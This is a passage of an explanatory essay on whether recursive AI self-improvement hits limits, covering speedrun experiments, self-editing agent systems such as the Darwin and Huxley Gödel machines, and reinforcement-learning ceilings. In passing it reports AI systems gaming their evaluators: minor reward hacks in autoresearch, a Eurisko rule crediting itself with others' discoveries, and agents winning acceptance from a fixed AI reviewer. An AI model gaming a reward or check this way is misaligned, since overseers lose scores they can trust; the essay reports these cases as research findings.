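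In a later experiment, METR gave six AI models the program that set record 78 and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimates that human contestants need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% speedup, and that they spend most of that time on ideas that fail. At that rate, Recursive's improvement from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds would have taken a human about 45 hours.

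### How agents get stuck

Another version of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time, so only the optimiser matters and faster kernels don't help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at it by agents built on 18 AI models. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human claim.

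Claude Fable 5 got the furthest, with 2,726 steps. It closed 41% of the gap to the human result on the first day and 82% after almost nine days. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and most found the same useful ideas. The better agents ran their experiments more carefully. Random variation between runs can hide a small improvement, and weaker agents often rejected an idea after a single run or mistook a bug in their own code for evidence against it. They stalled because they failed to recognise better versions, even though the evaluator could have confirmed them with more runs.

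Fable also reached something like a local maximum, where no single change helped any more. It then began to test pairs of changes that made the program worse separately but better together. Other agents made progress by repeating old experiments, because a change that had done nothing before could help once the rest of the program had changed. An agent that never repeated old experiments would have concluded too early that no improvements were left.

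Kimi K3 tried to improve Muon's polynomial. It correctly calculated new coefficients that brought the singular values closer to 1, but training got worse, so closeness to 1 was the wrong measure of improvement.

In an earlier experiment with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. The later agents kept improving without access to those records. They may still have known the relevant techniques from their training data, because everything that worked resembled published methods.

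### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent repeatedly edits a language model's training code without human help, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model has improved. Karpathy reported that an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 cut the time his nanochat program took to train a model as good as the largest GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction.

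People had already made that program very efficient. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate from January that the same training took 3.04 hours and cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The agent's 11% saving after two days is small compared with that 600-fold reduction in cost, but the agent found it in code that Karpathy had tuned by hand.

Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents then worked together on the five-minute task. They measured progress in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The group's best program scored 0.9372 after Recursive removed some minor reward hacks, which are changes that improve the score without improving the model in the intended way. Recursive's own system started from the same point and reached 0.9109.

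Recursive also started its system from a much more basic program. The system improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's result but worse than the 0.9109 it had found from the stronger start. The run from the basic program therefore did not reach the limit, even though it beat every public result, and there would have been no way to tell without the other run.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of process bounded self-refinement, because the evaluator is fixed and outside the system. The score can't fall below some minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly, but unlike a chip's peak speed, that minimum isn't listed on any data sheet.

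### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude's average speed-up had risen from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats the higher figure as a measure of how much Claude can speed up training code.

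The result depends heavily on how slow the program is at the start. A program can become 52 times faster with the same operations and memory traffic only if it starts at less than 2% of its roofline limit. Simple, unoptimised code could quite possibly start that low, and Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic's task runs on ordinary processors, not GPUs. If Claude could also reduce the operations or memory traffic, the starting program may have been closer to its limit. Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% on the speedrun because people had already been optimising that program for almost two years.

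Speed-up is also an unbounded measure, like mean time between failures. The time saved rose only from 67% to 98% of the original running time. The rise in speed-up from 3 to 52 times is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work, but speed-up can't keep growing at that rate for long on a fixed task. Another year of equal growth would require a speed-up of more than 900 times, which the hardware may not allow.

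### Can early records reveal a floor?

When we can't calculate a limit, we might try to estimate it by fitting a curve to past progress. The speedrun shows how badly this can go. Suppose an analyst in early 2025 had looked at the ten latest records, numbers 12 to 21. With n for the number of the record and T for the time in minutes, both of these formulas fit:

T = 60.6 / n

T = 2 + 3.05 × 0.873^(n − 12)

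The formula 60.6/n has no floor above zero, while the other levels off at 2 minutes. Both are within 2.5% of all ten records.

| Record number | Actual time in minutes | Formula with no floor | Formula with a floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.03 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 15 | 3.95 | 4.04 | 4.03 |
| 18 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.35 |
| 21 | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| 77 | 1.43 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

For the records the analyst could see, the formulas never differ by more than a few hundredths of a minute. By record 77 they differ by more than a minute. The actual time was below the 2-minute floor that one formula assumed, but almost twice as long as the other formula predicted. A floor of 1 minute would have fitted the ten early records to within about 3%, so those records contained almost no information about where the floor was, or whether there was one.

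A plateau in the NanoGPT speedrun record can also be mistaken for a hard limit. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had already applied a long list of optimisations, and then fell by 20% in three months.

The amount of work each improvement takes would be a better warning of a floor than the times themselves. If every 1% takes the same amount of work, there is no sign of a nearby floor. Near a floor, the work needed for another 1% has to rise steeply, and at the floor no amount of work can achieve it. METR's estimate of 16 hours is an average, so it doesn't show whether the work needed has been rising. Tracking that would also require a count of failed attempts, which the record list leaves out.

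Biologists have compared the same two types of curve over a much longer period. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh food, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples, so they can revive the ancestor and let it compete with its descendants. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates in these competitions, so the ancestor serves as a fixed standard, as MoHex did for Hex.

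In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations, with w for fitness, t for the number of generations, and a and b for constants estimated separately for each formula:

w = 1 + at/(t + b)

w = (1 + bt)^a

Fitness in the upper formula approaches a ceiling of 1 + a. The lower formula is a power law, in which fitness has no ceiling but eventually grows extremely slowly. The constant a in the power law is a little under 0.1, which corresponds to an exponent r of about −10 in the standard growth equation. Both curves look reasonable when plotted through the data. When the researchers refitted them using only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted values that were too low.

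This is a stronger test than checking which curve fits best, because the later data were not used to make the estimates. The bacteria also suited such a test better than the speedrun does, because they lived in the same conditions throughout and there were 12 populations to average over. The speedrun has a single history, during which contestants, tools and rules kept changing.

Lenski's bacteria must have some maximum growth rate, since a cell can't copy itself instantly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, similarly expect growth in any finite system to level off eventually in an S-shaped curve, but they consider it unknown when this would happen to AI research. Extended to 2.5 billion generations, the power law predicts that the bacteria would grow about 4.7 times as fast as their ancestor, compared with about 1.7 times after 50,000 generations. Some other species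 of bacteria already divide that quickly, so the power law, even without a ceiling, predicts nothing biologically impossible for a very long time.

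## Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun rewrote a training program, but the improvements they found did not make the agents themselves better. Other systems edit their own code and are usually evaluated on programming tasks, so a version that scores higher should also be better at writing the next version. Scores typically rise quickly and then level off, but few runs were long enough to show that the scores had reached a limit.

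### Eurisko

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining concepts and judging which results were interesting. AM started with sets, rediscovered numbers and primes, and then found less and less of interest. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for elementary concepts and which gave poor guidance on later ones. He therefore developed Eurisko, around 1980, in which heuristics could create, edit and score other heuristics.

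Eurisko designed a fleet that won the 1981 national tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had guided the search by hand and claimed about 60% of the credit. A flaw in Eurisko's evaluator also let one new rule reach almost the maximum score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers.

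Lenat's explanation of why his programs stopped making progress changed over time. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown traced AM's success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Small changes to rules, which were longer programs, mostly produced nonsense until Lenat designed a special language for writing rules. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that a lack of everyday knowledge had finally held Eurisko back, rather than the shortage of computing time they had expected. By then Lenat was leading Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand.

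### The Gödel machine

Nothing stopped Eurisko from adopting a harmful rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a design that requires a proof before every change. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. While one part works on the current task, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected reward than keeping the present code and continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the machine, including the proof search.

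If a Gödel machine keeps searching, it might find other rewrites later, so any rewrite it makes now must beat all of those too. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms. The machine may still never reach the best possible program. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and one of them may be that a certain rewrite would help. The machine can therefore stall below its limit without ever making a mistake.

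An agent that had to prove each change to its code would help before making it would probably stall at the start. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can prove in advance whether an extra tool, for example, will help an agent built on a language model, because that depends on how the model was trained and on the task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system consists of coding agents, each a language model with a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) never change, so an agent can rewrite only its scaffold.

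The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent. In each iteration, the search program picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The search program tests the copy on 10 tasks and, if the copy can still edit code, usually on 50 more. Every copy that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

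The program picks parents with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks a parent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has 0.047. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

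One run of 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. Agents could now view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file. They also began to retry when a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

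Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed or changed.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

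When the first agent made all the edits, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so nearly two thirds of the gain needed no recursion. Self-editing added another 11 points, but the full run also cost more than twice as much. In the full run, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the first agent made the edits, which is more direct evidence that the agents became better at editing. Polyglot is a less clean test of recursion, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents there while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks.

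The archive made a larger difference. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always edits the best agent so far would have abandoned them.

### When the model is too weak

Self-editing can also make a system worse. Eric Zelikman and colleagues' self-taught optimizer, STOP (2023), starts with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several new versions and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then runs the improver on its own code:

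Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(u, Iₜ₋₁)

Here Iₜ is the improver after round t, and u is the average quality of an improver's solutions to a set of other tasks. Average performance rose over a few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 proposed known search methods such as genetic algorithms.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. They propose that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate and evaluate its own operation, and they find no evidence that current models can fully do so. A simpler explanation for STOP's results is that successive versions get worse if a model's edits do more harm than good and the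 evaluator misses some of the harm, however well the model understands itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine tends to choose high-scoring agents as parents, but an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore pools each agent's test results with those of all its descendants. If the pooled results contain S successes and F failures, the agent's estimated value is S / (S + F).

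Suppose agent A passed 24 of 60 tests and its descendants passed 90 of 150, while agent B passed 30 of 60 and its descendants passed 60 of 150. B has the better score on its own, but A's family (A and its descendants) passed 54% of its tests and B's passed 43%, so the search will usually edit A. The choice is partly random, so agents from families with few tests can still be chosen.

As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew the true value of every family could imitate the Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate that value from the descendants it has created and tested.

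The Huxley machine also limits how many agents it creates. After N tests, it creates another agent only if N^a is at least the number of agents it already has, where a is a fixed exponent below 1. When a is 0.6, doubling the number of tests allows only 52% more agents. A graph of the best score against the number of tests would therefore flatten even if each new agent were as likely as ever to be an improvement.

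### Editable editors and changing evaluators

Solving the task and rewriting the agent take much the same skill in programming, but not in other fields. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, doesn't get better at editing code. Hyperagents, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, combine the agent that does the task and the agent that does the editing into one program that can change both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this as making the modification procedure editable.

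Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tested the best published paper reviewer from Hyperagents on 100 papers with known accept or reject decisions. It predicted about 73% of the decisions correctly, compared with 63% for a prompt written by people. A Huxley search over similar self-editing programs found a reviewer that predicted about 88% correctly. The published reviewer had therefore stalled well below what was possible, although the later search may have used a stronger model.

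Both systems keep the evaluator fixed, which causes a different problem. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote papers for a fixed AI reviewer, which by the end accepted all 75 papers in the test set. The score could rise no further, but the reviewer was only about 78% accurate on papers with human decisions.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators as well as its agents. Within each stage of the search, one reviewer scores all the agents while new reviewers compete on papers with known human decisions. At the end of the stage, the best new reviewer replaces the current one if it beats it, and the program deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. The total number of tests doubles from the end of one stage to the end of the next, so even re-scoring all the deleted results each time would take at most twice as many tests as the search itself.

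The human decisions stay fixed, so this process has a ceiling too. A reviewer that always gives the same answers can get only one of 101 possible scores on 100 papers, so strictly better reviewers can replace one another at most 100 times. Iacob and colleagues recognise that fixed human decisions may impose a ceiling, so they also reward new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

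A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best resulting writer, compared with 21.8% for the writer from a search with a fixed reviewer. All four preferred the first writer, but no human reviewers took part. In another experiment, agents wrote proofs for Olympiad problems. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, however, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

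The gains in programming are also uncertain because the test set was small. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best Red Queen agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best agent from a Huxley search with a fixed evaluator solved 21 (75.0%).

### What holds the scores down

The Darwin machine's best agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks. OpenHands, an agent that people built around the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. Human design and the machine's search produced scaffolds with nearly the same score, which suggests that the fixed model was the binding limit, though both may have missed the same improvements. On DeepSWE, the evolved scaffold added 13.3 points when GPT-6 Astra used little reasoning, 8.9 at medium effort and 2.7 at high effort. Thinking for longer apparently gave the model much of the same benefit as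 the scaffold.

Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing the 41 working agents that way would cost about $14,000, roughly two thirds of the budget for the whole run. In the two DeepSWE searches, validation tests used about 70% of the tokens and editing used 3–4%.

Agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time, so a lucky score can easily look like progress during a search. If 40 agents each had a true success rate of 40% and took 60 tests, the best score would average about 54%. This may be why the Darwin machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the search subset but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

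Noise also hides real improvements. A search needs about 5,000 independent tests of each agent to separate a 52% success rate from a 50% one by two standard errors. At the Darwin machine's prices, these tests would cost about $58,000. Running both agents on the same tasks would somewhat reduce the number of tests needed, but a search that can't afford enough of them will stall once its remaining improvements are small.

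To avoid picking an agent that scored well by luck, the Huxley and Red Queen searches choose the final agent using a low estimate of its success rate, one that the true rate should exceed with 95% probability. An agent that has passed all of its first 5 tests gets an estimate of 0.61, while one that has passed 45 of 50 gets about 0.8.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The Darwin machine's diagnosis step puts the agent's code, the log of one failed task and the test results into a single prompt. As the agent's code grows, it leaves less room for the log and test results, and eventually the prompt no longer fits. This would be a limit of the method rather than of the agents, since a better diagnosis step could read only the relevant files. Nothing in Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that 80 iterations came close to this limit.

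**Faulty tests.** Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because human reviewers had filtered it so that all the tasks should be solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

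That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that wrote correct code for every task could therefore score as little as 84%. It could also score higher if some of its solutions happened to match what the faulty tests expect, so 84% isn't a hard limit. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so an agent could pass a faulty test by remembering the official solution. Faulty tests can't explain why the Darwin machine stopped at 50%, but they would affect a search that started from a much stronger agent.

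### More evidence for each edit

Another obstacle is finding out what to fix. In the Darwin and Huxley machines, each edit responds to a single failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, show why that becomes inefficient with a simple model. An agent has L parts, d of which are faulty, and each task needs k parts that must all work. The chance of solving a task is then about

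((L − d) / L)^k

Suppose an agent has L = 100 parts and each task needs k = 10 of them. The agent solves 3% of tasks with 30 faulty parts, 35% with 10, and 90% with 1, so each repair raises the score by more than the one before. But the last fault is hard to find, because only one task in ten fails, and any of the ten parts that task needs could be the faulty one. If the agent compares two failed tasks, it can narrow the search to the parts that both need, usually one or two.

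The Mendel machine makes such comparisons and also compares agents from different families that attempted the same task. It raised the Polyglot score of the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The simple model assumes that a perfect agent exists and that the tests are always right, so it can't be used to determine whether a real agent would reach its limit.

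### Do these loops saturate?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Their evidence comes mainly from models that revise their own text without outside feedback, which often stop improving after a few rounds. Their only comment on the Darwin machine is that it still depends on benchmarks and criteria designed by people. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement is strongest when the evaluator is a formal checker and weakest when the system judges itself. Results from self-revision are therefore weak evidence about agents whose code has to pass tests.

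The Darwin Gödel Machine's run is too short to settle whether self-improving systems reach hard limits or only approach them. After 80 iterations, Zhang and colleagues didn't know whether a longer run would help. The DeepSWE searches look like better evidence of a plateau, because they continued long after they had found their best agents. Token counts in this table weight output five times as heavily as input.

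| | Huxley search, fixed evaluator | Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the whole run | 2,533 million | 2,877 million |
| Tokens used before the best agent appeared | 429 million | 587 million |
| Share of all tokens | 17% | 20% |
| Share of validation tokens | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of editing tokens | 52% | 52% |

Neither search found a better agent with the last 80% or so of its tokens. But most of those tokens were used to test existing agents, and about half of the editing was already done by then. The searches limited the number of agents to the number of tests raised to the power 2/3 for the first 600 tests, and to its square root after that. At 600 tests the limit was about 71 agents. The square root doesn't reach 71 until about 5,000 tests, so the rule allowed no new agents for more than 4,000 tests.

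Neither search can have produced more than a few dozen new agents after its best one. If there were 40, and each had a 1 in 15 chance of being better, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them was. The plateau therefore shows that improvements had become uncommon, but not that none were left.

Switching to a stronger model is another way to test whether a search has reached a lasting limit. Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents from their SWE-bench search. The starting agent scored 19.0%, no better than with the older model, but the evolved agent rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The newer model helped only in the evolved scaffold, so neither the model nor the scaffold alone had set a permanent limit.

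The same experiment on Polyglot gave a different result. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 35.6% of the tasks, more than the 30.7% that the evolved agent had solved with o3-mini. Replacing the model therefore raised the score more than all 80 iterations of the search had. The evolved agent solved 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about three tasks out of 225. The search had apparently corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the stronger model didn't have.

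In these experiments, the finished agents received a new model, but nobody continued the search with it. The results therefore show that the limit moved, but not how far a new search could have gone. Polyglot now has little room to measure further gains. When Liu and colleagues moved their evolved scaffold from Qwen to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%, leaving about 7 tasks on which any later version could do better.

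## Language models trained on their own outputs

The coding agents in the previous section could rewrite everything except the weights of the language model inside them. Developers can also change the weights by training a model on text it has written. If an outside checker scores the text, the model usually improves and then levels off below a perfect score. Without an outside checker, it may lose abilities it already had.

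### The training loop

Many reasoning models are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic ones, such as answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers, and learned ones, which are AI models trained to judge quality. Some developers combine the two, for instance by running tests and then having a model assess style.

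A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same problem. If r is an answer's reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), its advantage is

(r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all 16 are correct.

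A model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. As it improves, it starts to solve harder problems and can learn from them, which makes the loop recursive, but it stops learning from the easy ones. On a fixed set of problems, learning ends when the model solves each one either always or practically never.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how far such training can go. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and regularly tested the model on them, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, followed an S-shaped curve:

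R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For their longest run, the researchers fitted this curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500. The curve closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and adding the rest of the data raised it only to 65.5%. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

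When C is much larger than M, the gap below the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1/C^B. In this run B was 1.7, so each doubling of compute divided the remaining gap by about 3.2. In the gap test from the first section, p is 1 + 1/B, or about 1.6, so the gap never closes. This is only because the researchers chose a formula with an asymptote.

The successful prediction is better evidence that this model had a ceiling near 65% on this data. The ceiling estimated from the early data still depended heavily on the formula. A power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. The two formulas become identical at high compute, so the disagreement came from the early part of the run.

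### What raised the ceiling

The ceiling moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the training method. The largest reported increase, from 52% to 61%, came from calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers to reduce rounding errors. One group of GPUs writes the answers and another updates the weights, and rounding causes them to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training rule uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small differences can badly disrupt training. Without the higher precision, a researcher might easily have mistaken 52% for the model's limit.

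Larger batches, longer answers and a different loss function (the formula that training minimises) also raised the ceiling. So did dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Other changes mainly affected speed. When the first group of GPUs kept generating answers while the second updated the weights, the GPUs spent less time idle and the model reached nearly the same ceiling sooner. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial would have favoured the method with the lower ceiling.

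Whether a choice raises the ceiling or the speed depends on the rest of the method. After combining their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, the researchers reversed one choice at a time. Most of these versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Even the rounding correction made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because the new loss function was less sensitive to rounding errors.

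### New abilities or better odds?

A higher pass rate doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or only solves the same ones more often. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first probability to 90% but lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

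In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models trained with RLVR to the same models before that training, known as base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

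The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve, and that current methods fall far short of it. For all six training algorithms they tested, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, improved results however many attempts the model was given.

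A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer by luck, but lucky guesses can't fully explain the base models' lead. According to *Learning from Less* (2026), Wen and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning as well as the answer and concluded that RLVR does expand reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues, however, had checked some of the hardest problems by hand. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school maths questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. The lead also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

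Pass@256 measures what a model can find within a practical number of attempts, not a hard limit on what it can solve. A higher k would give a higher bound, and Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

### Longer training and more attempts

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model could do. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from a later version that had levelled off after 3,000 steps, increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, and compared the results with training for longer.

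| Training after step 3,000 | Extra hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

More attempts make it less likely that a hard problem yields no correct answer. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 16 attempts will all fail 85% of the time, but 512 will all fail only 0.6% of the time. More attempts also make training less likely to suppress correct answers that the model rarely writes. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others, which may include a correct one that didn't appear in the batch.

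Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the training method rather than a fundamental limit. Their results support this, although the gains were only 1 to 2 points and neither method consistently improved scores on some of the benchmarks. The results are weaker evidence of new abilities, because the analysis focused on single-attempt success.

### The edge of a model's ability

The two sides may have been testing different kinds of problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The initial training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer didn't count.

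On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the results may not hold for large models trained on internet text.

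Outside help can raise a model's limit by giving it a start on problems it never solves. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of each model's ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and the researchers trained each model on those solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

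The changes that RLVR makes can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Training had raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain.

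These results suggest that the base model already had most of the necessary skills. But favouring the answers to which it already gave high probability did not alone reproduce the gain on AIME, so the trained model's choices added something at a few important points. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, though a model that can do every step but always makes a wrong choice somewhere can't solve the problem.

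### Training without an outside check

If no one checks the answers, a model trained to imitate its own output has nothing to improve towards. Perfect imitation would reproduce the same model. In practice, each new model learns from a limited sample, so it differs slightly from the previous one by chance.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Errors accumulated over the rounds and rare content tended to disappear first, a process they called model collapse. Rare content can be lost by chance. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 texts and the next model learns from 10,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A model that only copies what it has seen can't recover the fact, and neither can its successors.

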